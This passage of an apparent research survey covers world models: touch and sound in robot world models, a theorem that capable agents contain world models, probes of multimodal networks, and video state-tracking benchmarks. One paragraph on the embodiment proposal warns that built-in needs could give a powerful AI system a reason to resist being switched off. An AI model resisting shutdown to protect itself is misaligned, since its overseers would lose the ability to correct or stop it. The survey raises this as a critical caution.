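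Success rose from 15.1% to 28.4% when image tokens could no longer attend to touch tokens but action tokens still could. Training the model to predict how the sensor surface deforms, and making the action tokens attend more to touch when contact changed, raised it further to 32.7%.

It is less clear why blocking helps. In a separate comparison of predicted frames with real ones, Wu and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the blocked and unblocked versions, though the blocked version's predictions stayed closer to those of the model without touch. Blocking also helped much less on a second set of simulated tasks, raising the number of successes from 42 to 48 out of 160.

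FeelWorld, by contrast, benefits from letting touch influence the picture during contact. The two results may be compatible, because Ma and colleagues keep their image encoder fixed and train only the predictor, whereas Wu and colleagues retrain the video generator's main network, which training on touch data can then damage more easily.

*Dream-Tac* (Lou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets touch influence everything and adds a gate that makes the image and action tokens attend more to touch when a touch image differs greatly from the one before. On six real tasks with 20 trials each, the model succeeded 51.7% of the time with vision alone, 74.2% with touch added and 83.3% with touch and the gate.

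| | Test | Vision only | Touch without special handling | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 120 real trials | 49.2% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 simulated trials | 15.6% | 15.1% | 32.7% |
| Lou and colleagues | 120 real trials | 51.7% | 74.2% | 83.3% |

In one of Lou and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to feel a mahjong tile and decide whether it completed a winning hand, with the cameras blocked. The vision-only model succeeded in 35% of trials and the full model in all of them. This gap accounts for about a third of the full model's overall advantage. The task is a good demonstration of touch, but a robot rarely has to work without vision. On the more ordinary task of inserting a USB plug, the full model succeeded only 35% of the time.

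Wu and colleagues also compared their model with π0.5, a robot model without touch that had already been trained on a lot of robot data. π0.5 did slightly better overall on the nine simulated tasks, at 36.7%, but the touch model did better on four tasks that depended heavily on contact, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt. On real robots, the touch model succeeded in 49.2% of 120 trials and π0.5 in 24.2%. In dim light, the model without touch dropped from 55% to 20% at inserting a power plug, while the one with touch still succeeded 50% of the time.

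### Sound

A microphone can pick up events that neither a camera nor fingertips can detect, such as water running in the next room. *Audio-Visual World Models*, a 2025 paper, defines audio-visual world modeling as action-conditioned prediction. At each moment, an agent receives a picture and a matching sound, then acts. The model predicts the next picture, the next sound and the reward, which is a score for how well the agent is doing. The agent never observes the full state of the world, so this is the same problem the Bayes filter addresses.

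The sound in this task is binaural, meaning that it has one channel for each ear. A single channel can reveal that water is running, but says little about where. With two, the sound usually reaches one ear slightly earlier. For ears 20 cm apart and a distant source at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the delay is roughly:

$$\Delta t=\frac{0.2\,\sin\theta}{330}\ \text{seconds}$$

A source 30 degrees to the right gives a delay of about 0.30 milliseconds. Unfortunately, so does a source behind the listener at 150 degrees, because the two angles have the same sine. Turning the head resolves this. If the listener turns 10 degrees to the right, the delay for the source in front falls to 0.21 milliseconds, while the delay for the source behind rises to 0.39. (Real heads also change the loudness and tone at each ear, which this formula leaves out.)

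A model that predicts binaural sound therefore has to relate sound to the agent's movement. This is a stricter requirement than adding a soundtrack to a video, where any plausible sound of running water would do, because the model has to predict how a particular tap will sound from the agent's new position. Whether sound also improves a robot's decisions is a separate question. As with touch, answering it requires comparing models that differ only in whether they receive that input.

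Nvidia designed Cosmos 3 to handle language, images, video, audio and action in one model. Sound is easier to include than touch because most online video has a soundtrack, while none of it records pressure. But soundtracks are full of music and narration, and they don't reduce the shortage of action data. A model that handles many kinds of data may also combine them poorly. For example, it could generate a convincing video with matching sound and still ignore a sound that contradicts the picture.

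### What holds the work back

Cameras produce roughly similar images whatever robot they are on, but touch sensors vary widely. Some film a soft surface, while others measure force at a grid of points. Robot hands also differ in shape, and a two-fingered gripper has no equivalent of a palm. Even sensors of the same model differ, so Higuera and colleagues had to retrain their touch encoder to allow for manufacturing differences and wear.

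*ME-Dex 1.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, presents a world action model that maps readings from different grippers and hands onto a standard model of a human hand. For example, the two sides of a gripper become a thumb and an index finger. The system also records which parts of the hand have no sensor, to distinguish missing data from an absence of contact. One encoder can then learn from several robots, although Li Auto's researchers say they have tried only a limited range of sensors.

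Touch data is also scarce. VT-WM was trained on about 83 minutes of recordings, compared with more than a million hours of video for V-JEPA 2. To get more touch data, Li Auto replays recorded robot movements in a simulator and reads the forces from simulated sensors. This provides thousands of examples, but they have the usual limits of simulated data.

The senses also run at different speeds. Touch sensors like the ones in VT-WM typically produce 30 to 60 images a second, but both VT-WM and FeelWorld work at six frames a second. In the 167 milliseconds between frames, an object can start slipping and fall much of the way out of the gripper. Dream-Tac also needs 619 milliseconds to produce its next set of movements, even after Lou and colleagues sped it up. ME-Dex 1.0 mainly uses new touch readings between sets of movements, so it may not react to a slip until the current set is finished.

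*TacPAC* (2026) adds a separate corrector that adjusts the movements while the robot carries them out. The corrector can look up the model's touch prediction, and blocking this access reduced success by 17 percentage points, even though the corrector still had the actual touch readings. So the prediction seems to help with fast corrections as well as with planning, probably because comparing a reading with the prediction reveals a problem better than the reading alone.

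Most of the experiments cover only a few tasks in familiar settings. Higuera and colleagues varied the robot's starting position, but planned with the same objects in the same scene as in training. FeelWorld's three tasks all involve a gripper. These experiments don't show whether a model that has learned to detect a cube slipping by touch would also detect a wet glass slipping.

### Is it really the touch?

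A model with touch also has more inputs, more parameters and often extra training goals, so it might do better for reasons that have little to do with the touch data itself. In FeelWorld, the gate kept touch out of the visual prediction when the gripper was moving freely, yet the error was still only about half that of the vision-only model (0.046 compared with 0.089), so some of the improvement must have another source. The touch versions trained on deliberately noisy inputs and on their own predictions, and Ma and colleagues don't make clear whether the vision-only model did too. The improvement was larger when contact began or ended, which is when touch ought to help most. There, the error fell from 0.127 to 0.055.

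In tests of ME-Dex 1.0 on 50 simulated tasks with varied scenes, the basic model without touch succeeded 86.9% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when it received touch readings, 90.6% when it also predicted future touch, and 91.9% when the designers limited the exchange of information between the senses to the middle of the network. Surprisingly, the finished model still succeeded 91.7% of the time when they replaced its touch readings with zeros, so it hardly needed those readings while performing these tasks.

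One explanation is that having to predict pressure during training may push the network to learn which visual details indicate contact, and it can then use those details without a touch sensor. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) does this deliberately, using a robot policy with touch to train one that runs on vision alone. If that works well, robots might need expensive sensors only in the laboratory. This kind of training can't help with the hidden cube, though, if the picture is the same in both cases.

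The extra parameters are unlikely to explain everything either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the version with unrestricted touch succeeded about half as often as the one with blocked attention, though it had nearly the same network and the same data. *TacDyn-WAM* (2026) found that predicting touch raised success by 13.6 percentage points when the model used a representation designed for touch. When the model used the encoder from Nvidia's Cosmos instead, success was 5.9 points lower than with no touch prediction, so a larger model with an extra goal can perform worse.

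Removing touch also hurts performance substantially on some tasks. *TouchWorld* (2026) tested a robot system on six tasks, including precise insertion and handling soft objects, with people sometimes disturbing the robot as it worked. Removing the touch readings reduced performance more than removing any other part, including the part that predicted future touch. Tasks like these may depend on touch more than the 50 simulated ones do.

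The cleanest comparison of predictions comes from *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026), which uses readings from sensor gloves. Its vision-only baseline is the same model with the touch readings set to zero, so both have the same number of parameters. Real touch readings reduced image error by 2.0%, and by 2.2% on unfamiliar tasks and objects. These figures cover the whole picture, most of which has nothing to do with what the hands are touching, so a small change could still include an important detail. Even so, both are far below FeelWorld's 31%.

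Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model the same picture and the same upward movement twice, once with touch readings from a hand holding the hidden cube and once with readings from an empty hand. They could then count how often the model predicts that the cube will rise in the first case but not in the second. Higuera and colleagues describe VT-WM as making this distinction with a cup, but their figures are averages over whole recordings, in which the camera often also shows whether the hand is holding the object.

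## Do current AI systems already contain a world model?

The claim that AI systems lack an internal world model can mean at least four things. Each kind of lack would show up differently in the behavior of a self-driving car whose sensors have just detected a child running behind a van.

| Claim | What it would mean for the car |
|---|---|
| There is no model at all | Nothing in the system depends on whether a child is behind the van |
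| The model is partial | The system represents the child and the van, but not how they are arranged |
| The model has no effect on behaviour | An engineer can work out from the network's activity that the child is there, but the car drives as if she weren't |
| The senses don't keep the model up to date | The system has good general information about children and vans, but still places the child on the pavement, where she was three seconds ago |

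Systems like V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 contain at least a partial world model, because their designers trained them to predict the next state. It is harder to judge whether the same is true of multimodal models, which are usually language models that also take in images or video, and of robots that only learned to copy recorded movements. Calling a model partial isn't much of a criticism by itself, because a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

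### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals. This holds even if nobody designed the agent to have one, which limits how far an agent can follow Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the sink and then turning on the tap, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$.

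For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's grasp of a cup works 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find that number from the robot's choices alone. The researcher sets a goal involving ten grasps, which the robot can meet either by succeeding at most $r$ times or by succeeding more than $r$ times. Each option has to begin with a different action, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen.

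With $r=6$, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent aims for that. With $r=7$, the chance of more than seven is only 0.38, and the agent switches to "at most seven". A switch at that point makes sense only if the grasp works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More grasps narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action gives the whole transition model, the $p$ of the Bayes filter. The error is at most:

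$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the grasp, with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent can handle goals of depth 50, and 0.01 at depth 5,000. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an event happens one time in a thousand, the error at depth 50 could be 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still contain almost no information about rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van.

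The result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent just has to rank its options. It would choose a side grasp over a top grasp whether their chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.1, so an observer can't infer those chances from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even part of the transition model from such an agent's choices.

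They also tried a simplified procedure on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also leaves out perception by assuming that the agent always sees the full state, as if a car were always told where the child is. The theorem guarantees a transition model, but a car also needs a sensor model and a belief that it updates with each observation.

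*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state and that act partly at random. The proof works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can pursue the goals in the proof by moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It needs the transition probabilities to make its first choice, but it never has to work out which state it is in.

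Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals are about what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. He adds that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer. A driver can't wander at random until the goal is met, so even the extended theorem doesn't show that a capable agent can find the child in time.

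The theorem's conditions are also demanding. The robots in the touch and V-JEPA experiments could each do only a few tasks, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to have a broad world model. Researchers have to examine a particular system to find out whether it has one.

### Reading a state from a network

One way to examine a network is to train a probe, a small separate program that takes the network's internal activity $h$ and predicts some fact about the scene. The simplest kind is linear:

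$$\hat y=Wh+b$$

If the probe works on new cases, the activity contains that fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

In the best-known early example, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could still recover which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that linear probes worked better when they labelled pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white.

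In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) looked for something similar in two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They generated 1,000 scenes, each with 6 to 12 simple coloured objects, and showed the models frames from a camera moving through each scene. Probes could identify an object's colour and shape almost perfectly, but could only partly recover its 3D position.

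To find the spatial information, Wang and Gao treated the activity for each object as a sum of two parts, one for what the object is and one for where it is:

$$h\approx u_{\text{what}}+u_{\text{where}}$$

Averaging the activity for "red cube" over many random scenes cancels out the cube's position and leaves the part of the activity that identifies the cube. After that part was removed, the remaining activity in the models' middle layers closely matched the layout of the scene.

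The models' answers didn't reliably follow this layout. In 50 scenes, Wang and Gao swapped the objects' colours without moving anything, and 41.0% of the answers about the order of distances changed. None should have changed, provided that the questions referred to the objects by their new colours. Moving the objects changed 48.6% of the answers, but some of those changes would have been correct. So both models had at least a partial map of the scene, mixed with irrelevant information about colour.

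### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A good enough probe could extract information about where things are from a photograph, but nobody would say that the photograph has a world model. A successful probe of a network may likewise find information that the rest of the network ignores. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models can spot dangers on construction sites, therefore tests separately whether a probe can find the information and whether the model uses it. It keeps both images of a matched pair out of the probe's training data, so the probe can't succeed by recognising the scene. To test use, it changes the model's activity.

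Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, did this with ten multimodal models. They asked each model which quarter of a picture an object was in and calculated the model's average activity for objects in each quarter. They then subtracted one average from another to get a direction, such as from top left to bottom right, and added five times this difference to the model's activity at the word for the object. Finally, they counted how often the model's answer changed to the new quarter, and compared this with how often it did so after a random change of the same size.

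In the first few layers, this had almost no effect, even though earlier research had found the spatial information there. In later layers it changed answers, by as much as 33 percentage points in one model. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the effect almost disappeared in eight of the ten models. But it was present in all ten when the prompt included an instruction to describe where the model saw the object.

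Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily erase the spatial information. Wang and Xu measured the effect immediately after the prompt, before a reasoning model would normally answer. In three models they also checked just before the answer, and the altered activity still pushed towards the new quarter. The change they added was much larger than the natural difference, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model can respond to than of what it normally relies on.

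Removing information from a model gives more direct evidence of whether the model normally uses it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does this for diagrams of nodes and connecting lines. It replaced the model's activity, in places where a probe worked well, with an average over the dataset, which removed the details of the particular diagram. All four models then became less accurate about node colour, node shape and line colour, so they must have been using some of the information the probe had found.

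Whether models use the spatial information they contain therefore depends on the type of information, the layer and even the wording of the question. These experiments need access to a network's internals, so they mostly cover fairly small, openly available models. The largest model that Wang and Xu tested had 32 billion parameters.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides the best evidence that good predictions don't require a good world model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions of the sun and up to ten planets, to predict the next position in the sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

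A network can predict an orbit without any information about gravity. For example, suppose a planet moves in a circle around the sun and turns through an angle $\theta$ between observations. If the sun is at zero, each coordinate of the planet follows this rule:

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;x_t-x_{t-1}$$

The rule contains no masses or forces, and a network can work out $\cos\theta$ from earlier positions. Ellipses need a more complicated rule, but the astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits from their geometry decades before Newton explained them.

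Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's laws by giving it a small amount of new training. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The correct formula is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. It found a different wrong formula for each of the five samples. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct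 formula every time.

One objection is that the network couldn't have learned the planets' masses from their orbits, because a small planet and a slightly larger one follow almost the same path around a sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training, which gave the network some information about the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses, but the formula was still wrong.

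Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, and the results complicate the earlier findings. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. But when the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. The networks also tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. They seem to have learned a partial model of the board, containing only what they needed to predict the next move.

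Partial models like this caused problems on new tasks. Networks that generalised more in line with the true board did better at learning other things about it, such as which player had more pieces.

The findings of Vafa and colleagues are compatible with those of Richens and colleagues, because the orbit network never had to pursue goals and so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two groups also define "world model" differently. For Richens and colleagues, it is an accurate prediction of the next state for each action, and the orbit network comes close to that in a world without actions. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to use the underlying state when it learns a new task. A car whose predictor meets only the weaker standard might drive well for years, until it has to infer something that its training never required.

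### Keeping the model current

These results don't show whether a system keeps its model up to date. In Wang and Gao's scenes, only the camera moved. The network in the Othello experiments received every move, so it never had to infer what had happened from partial observations. A real-world agent's world model also has to include how observations arise from hidden states, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* emphasises.

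Many multimodal models have no separate belief that they update at each step. Each time they produce an answer, they use the earlier inputs that fall within a limited window. This can work if the window contains everything relevant, but it is closer to keeping the full record than to running a Bayes filter.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses a separate module to maintain the probabilities of the hidden states and update them by Bayes' rule. The language model only chooses actions based on those probabilities. This could solve the updating problem where someone can write down the possible states and how they change, but writing them down is most of the difficulty for a busy street.

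### The missing body

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, argue that these models also lack a lasting representation of their own internal state. The paper, published in *Neuron* in 2026, calls this internal embodiment. In people, it includes hunger, temperature and fatigue, which the body has to keep within narrow limits. These signals also affect what people pay attention to, what they remember and how they treat others.

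The researchers suggest giving AI systems variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal, which would persist over time and influence what the system does. They don't think a system needs real hunger. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* adds uncertainty, confidence and processing load. In the same article, co-author Marco Iacoboni says that without internal costs, an AI system has no internal reason to be consistent, resist manipulation or avoid overconfident mistakes. He considers this a safety problem as well as a limit on performance.

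The paper's only test of its own uses a point-light display, about a dozen dots that mark the joints of a human body. People easily recognise the figure. One version of Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation, while two other versions did much better. But when the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed.

This is weak evidence for the argument, because recognising a figure in a picture tests outward perception. Some models improved at it without gaining a body, and Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and architectures to fix such failures. They also mention that newborns, who have never walked, can recognise these displays, so a lifetime of bodily experience can't be the whole explanation.

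The paper does propose more relevant tests. In one, an agent would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable while pursuing a task. In another, one agent's internal state would affect another's, to see whether the agents help each other. An earlier experiment offers some support for the second idea, since its simple learning agents behaved helpfully only when their internal states were linked. That result is still far from a multimodal model that people can trust.

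The safety argument is strongest for uncertainty. A persistent and accurate estimate of how well its cameras were working might have helped Tesla's system in the low-visibility crashes. But this doesn't require anything like a body. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty, and many robots monitor their battery and motor temperature. The pilots who landed through a jet in the simulator also show that having a body doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence.

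Giving AI systems needs could also create new risks. In the proposed energy test, a good agent would sometimes rest or look for food even when this conflicted with its task. Such needs could give a powerful system a reason to resist being switched off. A reader commenting on Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap* similarly asked why such a system would put human needs ahead of its own. Monitoring uncertainty carries much less of this risk, because a car can slow down when glare blinds its cameras without having a goal of protecting itself.

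## Can multimodal models keep track of a changing scene?

A multimodal model usually receives a video as a series of still pictures. A visual encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, a second network converts these into tokens, and a language model processes the tokens alongside words to produce an answer. *Semantic-Aware Adaptive Visual Memory for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) points out that such models are designed to receive the complete video in advance, whereas a car or a robot has to process a stream that is still arriving.

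Pictures also use a lot of tokens. The storage figures in *Visual-State Graph Memory for Streaming Video Understanding* (Mahdizadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) work out to about 200 tokens a frame, so 24 minutes of video at one frame a second takes about 280,000 tokens. A model limited to 3,400 tokens of video can hold roughly the last 17 seconds. It could instead spread those 17 frames over the whole 24 minutes, but they would be nearly a minute and a half apart. Either way, most models keep no running estimate of the scene, so they have to work out its present state from those frames.

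### The shell game

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. Because the cups look the same before and after each swap, a viewer can only track the ball by watching them move. The order of the swaps also matters. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right puts it on the right, but making the same two swaps in the opposite order puts it in the middle.

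In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) generated 100 videos of the shell game and a card version of it, each with three objects and five swaps. Every swap lasted two seconds, so a model that takes one frame a second would get at least two frames of each swap, the minimum for telling where the cups went. All the existing models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored about one in three, as guessing would. Most models were nearly perfect when nothing moved, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. They also did no better than chance with only two cups, even though the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

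Models had looked much better on an older test, the Perception Test, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on real recordings of cup games. But some of the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could get the answer from a single frame. On the 65 videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%. Other tests avoid the difficulty by spelling out the swaps. *MET-Bench* (2025) gives each swap as a line of text or a still picture, and VideoReasonBench draws arrows on the screen. With the arrows, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%.

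Transformers may also struggle for a theoretical reason. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before answering. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Networks with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller. If they are right, no such network can track the objects through videos of every length unless it writes down intermediate results, which lets it run through its layers more times.

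The proof doesn't cover three cups and five swaps, so it can't explain the failures in the test. A training experiment by Liu and Lee is more relevant. They trained a small model on 500 shell-game videos, giving it only the correct final answers, and after 60 passes through the data it still performed at chance.

Another model, the open Molmo2, needed very little extra training. Its earlier training included a lot of object tracking, and on request it can write out an object's coordinates every half second. But when asked where the queen of hearts ended up, it answers at once, without tracking the card, and does no better than chance. Liu and Lee trained it on 300 text examples, with made-up coordinates and no video, to write out the track first and then take its answer from the last position. This training took three minutes on one chip and raised its accuracy to 91%. The written track serves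 as a state that the model updates. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the track jumped from one identical object to another.

### VSTAT

In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced VSTAT, a much broader test than the shell game. It has 834 video clips and 1,500 questions. They generated 450 of the clips by computer, took 304 from YouTube and recorded the other 80 themselves. They wrote the questions so that no single frame or short segment would give the answer.

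One question asks for the net number of pages a reader turns, when some go forwards and some back. Another asks how many different volleyball players touched the ball. In a coffee-making task, a cup counts only if it received water in the first round and espresso in the second. Multiple-choice answers are scored as right or wrong, and numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.

| Score (%) | All questions | Computer-generated clips | YouTube clips | Clips the researchers recorded |
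|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 37.8 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, the best open model | 35.1 | 27.7 | 40.6 | 29.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of any model, but only 6.6 points above a program that ignores the video and always gives the most common answer for each task. Every open model scored below that program overall. People found the computer-generated clips easiest, but Gemini did worst on them. These clips tend to show similar objects undergoing many similar events, so recognising the kind of scene doesn't help a model much.

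The human participants could watch each video as often as they liked, so their score of 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would do in a single viewing at normal speed. The model scores date from the first half of 2026 and may not hold for models released since.

### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

Yu and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why the models fail. A model that takes one frame a second could miss an event that lasts a fifth of a second, so they slowed down some five-second clips by showing every frame five times. Each event then lasted at least a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.2% on these clips. Slowing the clips guarantees only one sampled frame per event, and tracking a cup swap takes two, so this test doesn't completely rule out a sampling problem. But the models also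 failed on Liu and Lee's videos, which did provide two frames per swap.

In the other experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the videos for three simple tasks with written lists of events. In one task, a die with coloured faces rolls across a surface, and the model has to count how many times the pink face lands on the bottom. The list gave the direction of each roll and the three faces visible after it. From this, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that pink was opposite red, then counted how often red came out on top. It solved all three tasks perfectly from the lists. With the videos, it was far from perfect even on five-second clips, and close to chance on clips longer than ten seconds.

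Yu and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. Perception here includes dividing a continuous movement into separate events, deciding what kind of event each one is, and using the same name for the same object throughout. Models can't yet do this reliably even for the simple clips, so Yu and colleagues had to do it for them by writing the lists by hand.

They also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning with the videos, using 70 questions from across the benchmark. More than half of the failures began with errors in event recognition. In a shell game, for example, the person swapped the centre and right cups, but the model recorded a swap of left and right. Most of the others were failures of entity association, or linking the same thing from one moment to the next. In a volleyball clip, the model noticed each touch of the ball but kept giving the same player a new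 shirt number. The least common failure was not updating the state. In one case the model correctly recorded that the ball was under the centre cup and that the centre and right cups had swapped, but still placed the ball under the centre cup.

Recognition errors compound as events accumulate. A model that recognises 90% of events correctly gets five in a row right 59% of the time, and twenty in a row only 12% of the time.

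More reasoning can't correct a faulty list of events, and in these tests it slightly lowered scores. When Yu and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, its score fell from 44.4% to 43.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.2%, while its reasoning version scored 28.2%. In one clip, a smaller Gemini model correctly counted four cups of espresso with low effort, but with high effort it counted some cups twice and answered six.

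Coding agents, which could extract frames and write their own analysis programs, did little better on a sample of 39 questions. Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 37.6%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.8%. Claude Code took about half an hour per question. When asked for the position of rider 14 in a horse race, it relied on the colour that the Kentucky Derby traditionally gives to that number and answered second, but the rider was twentieth.

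A later experiment complicates the diagnosis. In *Temporal Self-Distillation*, Venkatraman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B on 300 computer-generated clips without labels describing what happened in them. The model received 12 frames of a clip and learned to match its own predictions from 24 frames of the same clip. Its VSTAT score rose from 34.7% to 37.4%, still just below the score from always giving the most common answer.

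Most of that gain, 2.4 of 2.7 points, came from changing the language model while leaving the visual encoder unchanged. The encoder must already have been supplying useful information that the language model had failed to combine across frames. Part of the apparent visual failure therefore occurs after encoding. But the effect is small, and the method clearly helped only one of the eleven models that Venkatraman and colleagues tried.

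### Longer videos and sound

Most VSTAT clips last less than 30 seconds, and the model answers a question about the whole clip. An assistant watching a live stream would have to notice for itself when something relevant happened. *OmniPro* (2026) tests this with 2,700 standing instructions, such as counting the players on the field whenever the referee blows the whistle. Sound is necessary or helpful for 84% of them.

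In the simpler of the test's two modes, the model is asked whether an event has happened, once shortly before it and again shortly after. Both answers have to be right, so a model that always reports the event fails. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 40.4%, and the best open model scored 25.8%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it drafted the questions. People checked the drafts and kept about 30%.

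All the models did much worse later in the videos. For events after the three-minute mark, they scored on average only 37% of what they had scored in the first minute. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 38.5% to 17.9%. In the harder mode, where the model controls when it responds, MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell from 29.1 to 0.3 out of 100.

This may not be forgetting, because in the simpler mode the model receives every sampled frame up to that point, and the second question comes within three seconds of the event. For many of the tasks, the evidence is in the newest frames, which the longer input may make harder to use. Late events may also be harder in themselves. A running count, for example, includes more items by then. The averages don't separate these two explanations.

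Adding sound to the video raised the average scores of five models by between 2.4 and 11.1 points. But the models did worst on events that required combining sight with a sound other than speech, scoring between 15.3% and 22.3%. Adding a second sense sometimes lowered scores. On simple event alerts, the model video-SALMONN 2+ scored 42.4% with sound alone and 37.2% with both sound and video. A system that weighted its senses by their reliability, as people appear to do, should not lose accuracy in this way.

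### Adding a memory

Suppose a mechanic tightens a screw, and 79 seconds later someone asks which tool he used. The recent frames no longer show the tool. To handle such cases, Mahdizadeh and colleagues have one model take written notes on the video as it arrives, before anyone asks a question. At regular intervals, the model writes a one-sentence caption, short descriptions of the objects, and relations such as "mechanic, holding, screwdriver".

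The system then has to determine whether this screwdriver is already on record. It does this by comparing relations, whereas trackers in cars compare positions. If a mechanic was holding a screwdriver earlier and is holding one now, it is probably the same screwdriver. The system keeps a single entry for each object, with a dated history of its condition and position. When someone asks a question, a second model receives the most relevant entries, the log of captions and some recent frames.

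Mahdizadeh and colleagues compared this with giving the same model only recent frames, using the same number of tokens. This is a demanding comparison because a simple window of recent frames already matches or beats many published systems for streaming video. Across seven models, the notes raised scores on questions about the past by 5 to 10 points without lowering scores on questions about the present. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on questions about the past rose from 53.9% to 61.2%. Without the object entries, it scored 57.5%, so about half of the improvement came from keeping track of individual objects.

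The notes also helped on *OmniPro*, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 19.5% to 24.7% and InternVL3.5-8B from 12.1% to 18.8%. These comparisons are less controlled because the version with notes had no fixed token limit. InternVL3.5's score for reporting changes of state rose from 7.2% to 20.4%, but its score for keeping a running count fell from 5.3% to 4.7%.

If the model that writes the memory mistakes one swap for another, the mistake goes into the record. Comparing relations wouldn't help with the shell game either, because three identical cups on a table have much the same relations to everything else. Mahdizadeh and colleagues used four streaming video benchmarks, but not VSTAT or the shell game, so their gains are stronger evidence of better recall than of better event tracking.

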